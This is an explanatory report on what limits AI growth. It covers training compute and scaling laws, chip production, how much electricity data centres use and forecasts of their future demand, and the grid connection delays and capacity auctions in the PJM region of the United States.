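# Physical and economic bottlenecks on AI growth: electricity, chips, training costs and data

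## What AI development consumes and what makes an input a bottleneck

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Finding good values for those numbers takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers have improved their models largely by doing several times more of it each year. The computing power used for this arithmetic and the total number of calculations are both called compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that maintains a public database of AI models, estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which need electricity. Models also need data to learn from, and all of this costs money. How long AI can keep growing at its recent pace depends on how fast the supplies of chips,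 electricity, data and money can grow.

### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word on average. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in one long computation, the training run. This stage is called pre-training. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce tokens in answer to a request, with its parameters fixed.

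Both activities require arithmetic on decimal numbers, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to estimate the size of a run. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Learning from the token then requires a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four operations more. Hence:

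training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The estimate omits the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long passages at once. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, still uses the estimate as the standard approximation, but counts only the active parameters in "mixtures of experts". These models, which include many recent ones, send each token through only some of their parameters. Inference has no backward pass, so *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, puts its computation at 2 × parameters × tokens.

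Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure. Meta's team used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which together draw about 11 megawatts, excluding other equipment. Each chip delivered about 400 trillion FLOP per second, 41% of its theoretical speed. At that rate, the arithmetic alone takes 67 days. The run stopped and restarted many times, and the team attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty processors.

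Once trained, the same model needs about 810 billion FLOP to process each token, so after about 47 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

### Why developers keep making the runs larger

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. Such regularities are known as scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form:

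L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. In the 2020 experiments α was about 0.05, and the fitted equation had no floor. With those values, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. More compute improves a model predictably, but each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Continued improvement therefore requires multiplying compute, which is why its growth runs into the limits of physical supplies so quickly.

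A scaling law is a curve fitted to experiments, and its slope differs from one setting to another. Loss is also not the same as useful skill, so the Llama team related compute to the model's loss on test questions, and then related that loss to the share of questions it answered correctly. Their forecast, extrapolated from much smaller runs across four orders of magnitude of compute, was only slightly below the large model's actual score on a science test.

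Developers must also decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on a larger model. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), based on more than 400 trained models, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute and four times the data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, which means that data needs grow roughly as the square root of compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum that Meta's own experiments predicted. Developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter than the rule suggests, to make inference cheap.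 According to *UberWeb*, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter.

### How fast training compute has grown

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Training compute for the largest models grew faster until about 2018, then slowed to roughly 4 times a year. For the leading language models, it grew about 5 times a year from 2020. As a check, Epoch projected growth of 4 and 5 times a year from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This gave between 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2023. Epoch estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

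Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5 times a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest known training run is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In early December, Our World in Data, a research publication that charts Epoch's figures, put that run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

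That record implies slower growth than the trend. The previous record in Epoch AI's data, set by xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record did not quite double in fourteen months. Missing data may partly explain this, since about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure. Training compute also does not grow with every release. Epoch AI has pointed out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. Growth of four to five times a year describes the period since 2010 well, but it is a less reliable description of the last year and a half.

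All these figures cover only the run that produced the released model, not earlier experiments. Counting those experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5. Research, training and inference all use the same stock of chips, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all three.

### Chips, power, data and money

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three sources. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Longer runs are the cheapest of these because they need no new equipment, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a run that began too early. Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months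 are therefore not worthwhile, and that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. After that, sustaining the growth in compute takes more chips and therefore more power.

Money limits how much of the other inputs a developer can buy. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year as the year before. If compute grows 5 times a year, spending must therefore grow a little over 3 times a year, and measured training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grow faster than that, they take a rising share of the world's AI compute, which cannot continue indefinitely.

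Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training run used 246 million hours of H100 time, which would cost about $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. To estimate electricity use, it multiplied the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 to include the rest of the computing hardware and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion, which gives a peak of about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Average draw in training is about three quarters of that peak, which brings the estimated total to 310 gigawatt-hours. These estimates are rough because they rely on vague public statements by xAI.

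Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. One gigawatt of power for one hour is a gigawatt-hour of energy, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so in 13 days it could produce the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4. Using that energy over 100 days requires a steady 129 megawatts. Using it over 50 days requires 258 megawatts and a grid connection twice as large, although the energy bill hardly changes. For inference, Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, so a billion such answers a day would average 25 megawatts.

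### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Writers on AI use "bottleneck" to mean an absolute limit, a long lead time or a high price, and these problems have different remedies.

An absolute limit is a quantity that nobody can increase by paying more or waiting a reasonable time. The amount of text that people have already written is close to such a limit. A developer who has used all of it can only find a substitute or train models to learn more from each token.

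When the bottleneck is lead time, supply can grow, but only after a delay. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A buyer cannot get one next month by paying for it today, but the shortage ends when the building opens, provided that its owner ordered enough capacity. If the number of chips per run keeps growing by a factor of 1.69 a year, it will triple in those 2.1 years, so a data centre sized for present needs will be a third of the necessary size when it opens. Lead time therefore limits the speed of growth, and it most harms buyers who did not foresee the demand.

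An expensive input is still available to anyone willing to pay for it. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, the electricity used to train Grok 4 cost between $25 million and $62 million. Doubling the price would have added 5 to 13% to the cost of the training run, and few developers would cancel a frontier model over an increase of that size.

The same input can be a bottleneck in different senses over different time horizons. A data centre that already uses all of its grid connection's capacity may be unable to get another megawatt this month at any price, but in five years money may be the only constraint.

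When several inputs are short at once, the one scarcest relative to need limits progress. That input is the binding constraint, and adding more of the others achieves nothing until its shortage eases. For example, a hypothetical data centre has 10,000 H100s and a 17-megawatt power connection, just enough at 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Its owner wants to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run at the speed per chip that Meta achieved.

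| Chips owned | Grid connection | Chips that can run | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 MW | 10,000 | 110 days |
| 20,000 | 17 MW | 10,000 | 110 days |
| 10,000 | 34 MW | 10,000 | 110 days |
| 20,000 | 34 MW | 20,000 | 55 days |

When a data center has no power for additional chips, doubling the number of chips doubles the hardware bill but saves no time, because the new chips can't run. In practice, the limit is a little less strict. Average power draw is below the peak, so a careful operator could fit in some extra chips, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. These measures get more computation from the available power but don't end the shortage.

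Venkat Somala reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026 that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory is the stacked memory that supplies the processor with data. Making more processor dies would therefore not have produced more finished AI chips.

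Megawatts, memory chips and tokens can't be compared directly, so it is hard to tell which will become the bottleneck. In its study of whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI compared them by estimating how large a training run each supply would allow. Data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies had already discussed building, would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10 to 300 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

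## How much electricity AI uses and how much it will need

### From one chip to a data centre

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but a data centre needs about 1,700 watts for each one, as in the estimate for Grok 4. The other 1,000 watts or so power the servers and network equipment around the chip and cool the building, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. At that rate, Epoch AI calculates that the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts.

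Most AI chips, including the H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity at peak operation in data centres with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. For every 100 watts the GPUs draw, the rest of the server draws 53, network switches and other computing equipment draw 21, and cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion add another 70. Epoch AI derived these numbers mostly from Nvidia's specifications, and real buildings differ, partly because some chillers are twice as efficient as others.

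Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total power use to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's breakdown uses a PUE of 1.4, which applies when everything runs at full load. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, puts the average over a year at 1.145 for American AI facilities. An owner needs a power supply large enough for the peak, but the energy bill depends on the average.

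The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year for fifteen years. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, documented this growth in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). According to the report, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in a data centre with a peak demand of around 150 megawatts, or 5% of the local utility's peak load.

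### The largest training run of 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in training compute and projected a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which is 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and about 210 times that used to train GPT-6 Astra. Llama's training run drew 27 megawatts, so with the chips and methods of 2024, the projected run would need 5,000 times as much power, or 135 gigawatts. That is more than a quarter of the 477 gigawatts that American power plants produced on average in 2023.

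Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this figure. The arithmetic that AI chips do per watt had improved by a factor of 1.28 a year since 2010, which makes about 4 by 2030. Developers were also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. These are less precise, but an H100 processes them twice as fast, so Epoch AI allowed another factor of 2. Finally, training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, and a run three times as long needs only a third of the power at any moment. Together these give:

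4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 208

208 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts, which is only about 0.5% of the generating capacity installed in the United States but a lot for one customer. The largest aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-intensive factories, use around one gigawatt. Six gigawatts is also about seven times the capacity of the 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has contracted to buy.

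Better chips and lower-precision arithmetic reduce the energy a training run uses, but a longer run only spreads the same energy over more days. Llama 3.1 405B trained for 72 days, and the 2030 run would take three times as long, about 216 days. If its average power draw were three quarters of its peak, as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, it would use about 23 terawatt-hours, 75 times as much as Grok 4.

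A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI made a new forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest run of 2030. They used the same reasoning in the form of growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.26, power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, close to the historical rate of 2.2. The projection to 2030 uses different rates, combined at random from plausible ranges, and gives growth by a factor of between 2.2 and 2.9 a year.

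| | 2024 projection | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27 MW (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 100 MW (early 2025) |
| Compute, growth per year | about 4.1× | 4.2× |
| Efficiency, growth per year | about 1.4× | 1.33× to 1.52× |
| Run length, growth per year | 1.2× | 1.1× to 1.2× |
| Largest run in 2030 | 6 GW | 4 to 16 GW |

The main reason to expect power use to grow faster than projected in 2024 is that training runs may lengthen more slowly than assumed. Many already last around 100 days, and the risk of being overtaken by a later starter discourages much longer ones. If runs lengthen by only 10% a year, they will be 1.6 times as long in five years, compared with 2.5 times at the 20% assumed in 2024. Developers would then have to make up the difference by running more chips at once, which takes more power. Growth also starts from a higher level than projected. The 2024 projection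 had power growing about 2.4 times a year, which would have brought Llama's 27 megawatts to only 65 a year later, but by then the largest runs had already passed 100.

This method's weak point is that it treats the growth rates as independent. EPRI acknowledges that a developer who can't extend a run may accept a smaller one. More efficient chips may also not save power, because developers can use them to do more training with the power they have. The upper end of the range requires developers to keep more than quadrupling compute every year, whatever happens to the cost.

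Known training runs have fallen behind that pace since Grok 4, but construction has kept up better. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for computing power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects the first phase of a new Meta data centre to open by early 2028 with 1.7 gigawatts, within the 1 to 2 gigawatts that EPRI forecast for the largest training run of that year. Companies are thus building sites of about the predicted size, but they may not use a whole site to train one model, since they can also run finished models there.

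### Total demand

Training runs are only part of AI's electricity use. Epoch AI estimated that all AI data centres together had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost equal to the peak demand of New York State. Its researchers multiplied the number of chips of each type that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022 by the chip's rated power, then multiplied the result by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. The estimate is therefore the power needed if all these chips ran at full load at the same time. If the data centres drew half of that on average, they would use 15 gigawatts.

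This capacity has grown faster than forecasters expected. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the capacity of AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 gigawatts in 2030. If half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, as EPRI assumes, the country was already halfway to that figure at the end of 2025.

Most energy agencies measure data centres' electricity use in terawatt-hours per year and include data centres unrelated to AI, such as those that store files or serve websites. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt used continuously is 8.76 terawatt-hours per year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. It projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average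 of 108 gigawatts. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 1.5% in 2025, and slightly more than Japan uses today, according to the IEA.

The IEA's projection implies that growth in data centres' electricity use will slow. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more. The IEA expects total use to double by 2030, which is growth of 14% a year, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple, which is 25% a year. It considers faster growth unlikely in the near term because chips, electrical equipment and grid connections are in short supply, but it says demand could be higher after 2030.

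The most detailed estimates for the United States come from Berkeley Lab, which reported in December 2024 that data centres' electricity use had risen from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It expected them to use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity, according to Mytton (2025), in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*.

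In June 2026 Smith and colleagues revised these numbers. They estimate that consumption was 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. Their central case for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, an average of 74 gigawatts and 11.8% of American electricity. Setting every uncertain assumption low gives 521 terawatt-hours for 2030, and setting every one high gives 843, or 9.5% to 15.3% of American electricity. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 9% to 17%, which is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

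### Why the forecasts disagree

Berkeley Lab's central case for data centre electricity use in the United States is 68% of the IEA's projection for the entire world. The two are hard to reconcile, since the IEA had estimated the American share at 45%. In 2025 the IEA used a method similar to Berkeley Lab's but projected only about 430 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about how many chips and servers companies will install. Their model uses shipments and average lifetimes to estimate how much equipment is running in a given year, then multiplies this by the power each type of server draws and by the building's PUE. Orders give a fairly good view of shipments for six months to two years, but later years are guesswork. The market researchers who supply the data recently cut their forecast for AI chip shipments in 2030 by as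 much as half, while raising their revenue forecast, because they now expect fewer but more powerful chips. Berkeley Lab's central case also counts every custom AI chip, such as those Google designs for itself, as if it were in the United States, although Google runs some in Europe and Asia. This probably makes the American total too high.

Other forecasts vary even more. Brookings, an American think tank, cites a Deloitte forecast of 1,065 terawatt-hours for the world's data centres in 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a forecast by the research organisation RAND that AI alone may need up to 327 gigawatts of capacity. RAND extrapolated this from the growth in chip supply. Ostrovsky extrapolates to 100 gigawatts for AI in the United States. For these two capacity forecasts, the table gives average power assuming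 that data centres draw half their capacity.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Published figure | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centres | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| Deloitte | World, all data centres | 1,065 TWh | 122 GW |
| RAND | World, AI only | up to 327 GW of capacity | up to 164 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres | 521 to 843 TWh | 59 to 96 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US, AI only | 100 GW of capacity | 50 GW |

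RAND's upper figure for AI alone is about 50% higher than the IEA's figure for all the world's data centres, partly because RAND continued an exponential trend while the IEA allowed for shortages that would interrupt it.

The difference between capacity and actual use causes further confusion. Dominion, the main electricity supplier in Northern Virginia's data centre district, has reported that its data centres use 60% of their capacity on average, and experts consulted by Epoch AI suggested 40% to 50% for the industry. Owners keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, and the IEA notes that they often request a large connection and then fill the building with servers gradually. Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) gave Berkeley Lab's range for 2028 as annual energy use of 74 to 132 gigawatts, but the lab's 325 to 580 terawatt-hours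 correspond to averages of 37 to 66 gigawatts. The article's figures are twice as high because they describe the capacity data centres would need if they used half of it on average.

The electricity used by a fixed number of AI servers depends on how heavily they are used, and there is little measured data on this. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers running finished models will use an average of only 20% of their computing capacity, because owners need enough servers for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, though some industry experts told them it may draw as much as half. Raising both assumptions from 20% to 30% increases the 2030 forecast from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours for the same number of chips.

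Forecasters who plan for power plants and grids often start from customers' requests for power instead of from equipment. This produces much higher numbers, because a developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, or at none. By February 2025, companies had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to supply 99 gigawatts of new demand, including 41 gigawatts for data centres. The total was more than the highest load the Texas grid had ever carried. S&P Global (2026) expected data centres in Texas to draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, 3.6 gigawatts more than the year before. At that pace, adding 41 gigawatts would take more than eleven years.

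Efficiency is the hardest factor to predict. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating a video or running a long autonomous task can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer, and these uses are growing quickly. In the United States, total consumption has risen despite the efficiency gains.

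Some past savings are also no longer available. During the 2010s, companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms into large, well-run data centres, which cut the energy used for cooling. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) points out that the major AI companies start out in such data centres. At an average PUE of 1.145, eliminating all cooling and conversion losses would save less than 13% of an AI facility's electricity. Larger savings have to come from better chips, better models and fuller use of the servers.

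### The risk of building too much

In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and computers in homes and offices use far too little to make up the difference. But senior officials believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants, at great cost to their investors. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) warns that the same thing is happening with AI.

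Lovins argues that nobody can forecast AI's electricity needs with confidence, because they depend on how many people will pay for AI and how much energy each use will take, both of which are changing fast. Companies may build hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of power plants and grid equipment for data centres that never open or can't pay their bills, and other electricity customers could have to cover the cost. He pointed out in May 2025 that the boom was hardly visible in national statistics. American grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by 2% in 2024, while data centres' share went from 4.4% to 4.5%.

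That last observation is out of date. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 14% more electricity in 2024 and 22% more in 2025, though the 2025 figure includes some projected shipments. They expect a 29% increase in 2026. S&P Global forecast growth in 2026 of more than 50% in Ohio and Iowa, more than 100% in Indiana, and 35% in Georgia, where technology companies themselves had argued in 2024 that the local utility's forecast was too high. The coal industry's forecast covered the next two decades, whereas much of the growth expected in the next year or two comes from chips that customers have already ordered.

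Other evidence since then supports Lovins. Berkeley Lab lowered its estimates for 2023 and 2024 after learning that manufacturers had shipped fewer GPUs than it had thought. The Texas figures show how far requests can exceed actual growth. Lovins also objected to forecasts that data centres would cause half to three quarters of the growth in American electricity demand, and considered about a quarter plausible. Smith and colleagues put the share at a third for 2024 to 2030, by comparing their central case with the forecast of the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Homes, factories and other users would account for the rest, so if AI companies needed less power than expected, a utility could sell some of the surplus to them.

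Demand has therefore been real and has grown faster than Lovins suggested, but an overbuild is still possible. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years, while a gas or nuclear plant runs for decades. An AI company that loses customers can stop buying chips within months, but the utility that built a plant for it must keep paying for that plant. Utilities can't avoid this risk by waiting until demand is certain, because supplying a large new site often takes years. Lovins proposes that state regulators require developers to guarantee payment for the power they request, backed by bonds or insurance. Speculative requests would then cost money, and the price of the insurance would reflect insurers' estimates of the risk that a developer won't pay.

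## Why connecting a data centre to the grid takes years

A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years. Getting power to either can take much longer. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts may need new lines and substations, and sometimes the region needs new power plants before it can serve the site. Utilities, grid operators and regulators control most of this work, so even a well-funded developer has to wait.

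The waits are easiest to follow in the region served by PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States. Its network supplies 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and Virginia. PJM plans the high-voltage network and runs the wholesale electricity market, while local utilities own the lines and deliver the power. PJM has forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between states, issued the order.

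### The request and the study

Suppose a company wants 500 megawatts for a data centre in Pennsylvania. It applies to the local utility, because the grid operator, PJM, has a queue for power plants but none for large users. The utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the load. It also reports the project to PJM, which plans the wider network from a long-term forecast of demand. Twelve utilities presented such reports in September 2026, and PJM began assessing how likely the projects were to go ahead (PJM, 2026).

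Engineers use a computer model to study how a new data centre would affect the grid. They set demand to the level expected in the most difficult hours, add the data centre's demand, and simulate the failure of major lines and power plants one at a time. If a failure would overload a remaining line or let the voltage fall too far, the utility has to strengthen the network. Electricity spreads along every available path, so new demand in one county can overload a line in another.

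In PJM these studies take about two years. In November 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a process that would cut this to one year by studying new data centres and power plants together. Applicants would also have to put up money earlier and prove earlier that they are ready to build, which should discourage speculative requests. Some large customers dislike the plan. John Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that a combined queue would slow both power plants and data centres.

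Power plants wait even longer for a connection. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, reports that their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Gillett partly blames first-come, first-served queues, which can leave a valuable project stuck behind a less important one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, cites Berkeley Lab research showing that the median American power project that opened in 2025 had taken five years from request to operation. These power plant delays affect a data centre only if its region doesn't have enough power plants to serve it.

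### Upgrades, equipment and construction

After the study, the utility has to build the upgrades. In PJM, a large data centre that wants full service would probably have to wait until all of them are finished, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner. A site may need only a bigger substation, or it may need a new line through several counties, which requires land and permits. Permits take months to years, and an environmental impact statement takes more than two years, says the consultancy Deloitte.

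Some of the equipment is also scarce. The grid carries electricity at high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it near the customer. Switchgear consists of heavy switches and circuit breakers that cut off a faulty section before it damages the rest. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* gives an average wait of more than three years for generation step-up transformers, the type that connects power plants to the grid. Utility Dive reports that data centre builders face transformer delays too, and a boom in factory construction had already strained the supply of switchgear in 2023.

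| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the data centre | 12 to 18 months | Axios |
| Grid study in PJM | about 2 years (1 year under the proposed process) | PJM |
| Environmental impact statement, if required | more than 2 years | Deloitte |
| Delivery of a step-up transformer for a power plant | more than 3 years | Business Report |
| New power plant, from request to operation | median of 5 years | Osmonbekov |

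A developer can put up the building during the study, but the utility doesn't know which equipment the upgrades need until the study is complete. If the study takes two years and the utility then waits three years for a transformer, power arrives after five years. A data centre begun on the day of the request and finished in 18 months would have waited three and a half years for power. The utility could order the transformer before the study ends, but would have to find another use for it if the project were cancelled.

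The slowest step is adding power plants. A data centre can avoid that wait only where existing plants can cover its demand, and PJM no longer has enough plants to do that.

### Why a grid with spare energy can be short of power

Power plants and lines have to be large enough for the hour of highest demand, so much of their capacity is idle for most of the year. Take a hypothetical region with 10 gigawatts of power plants, where demand averages 6 gigawatts and peaks at 9.5 on a hot afternoon. Over a year, its plants could produce 35 terawatt-hours more than customers use. A new one-gigawatt data centre running day and night would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of that surplus. But on the hot afternoon it would raise demand to 10.5 gigawatts, half a gigawatt more than the plants can supply.

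In practice the region would run short of power earlier, because plants break down and need repairs. PJM therefore aims to have 20% more capacity than the highest demand it expects, enough to limit shortages to about one every ten years. Goldman Sachs projects that data centres' share of peak summer demand in the United States will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027.

Power lines have limits too, so a plant in Ohio can't supply a data centre in Virginia if the lines between them are full. PJM divides its territory into areas and calculates how much capacity each one can import. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) states that late transmission upgrades significantly affected these limits for Virginia's main utility and for the area around Baltimore and Washington. New demand is also unevenly spread. The utility AES Ohio expects 6.3 gigawatts of it by 2032, which would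 nearly triple its present peak.

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is getting it to them. That is fair for total energy over a year, but PJM's latest auctions show that its entire region is short of capacity at peak hours.

### PJM's capacity market

PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available in future years. Owners offer to have a plant ready when the grid needs it, and PJM pays a single price for the offers it accepts. This capacity payment comes on top of what owners earn by selling electricity. Large users can also take part by agreeing to reduce their demand. The price is in dollars per megawatt per day, and PJM counts only the output it expects a plant to deliver reliably when shortages are most likely.

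| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Capacity above peak demand | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

In the most recent auction, in July 2026, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, slightly more than the year before. These were the first two auctions in which the region as a whole missed the requirement. Part of the gap comes from a higher requirement, but the capacity PJM bought wouldn't have met the 2024/25 requirement either. A shortfall means running the grid with thinner reserves and more risk, though PJM points out that it doesn't necessarily mean blackouts.

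The price would have been much higher without a cap, which PJM set together with FERC and the region's governors. PJM simulated the auction without the cap and got a price of $555 per megawatt-day, and $777 around Chicago, according to Modo Energy. The total cost would have been $29.7 billion. The cap protects customers, but PJM says it can also discourage investment in new supply.

High prices have so far attracted little of that supply. New plants and improvements to existing ones contributed 525 megawatts to the July auction, about a thirteenth of the shortfall. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, too late for most investors to respond with a new plant if one typically takes five years. It normally holds auctions more than three years ahead and is working back towards that schedule. The next auction is due in December 2026. In August, PJM asked FERC to approve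 a separate emergency purchase of capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM thinks data centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038.

High prices have little effect on demand from AI companies either. At $325 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt of capacity costs $119 million a year. A gigawatt can run about 590,000 H100 chips, which would rent for about $10 billion a year at $2 an hour each. The capacity payment is about 1% of that rental value, so AI companies have good reason to pay it and keep building.

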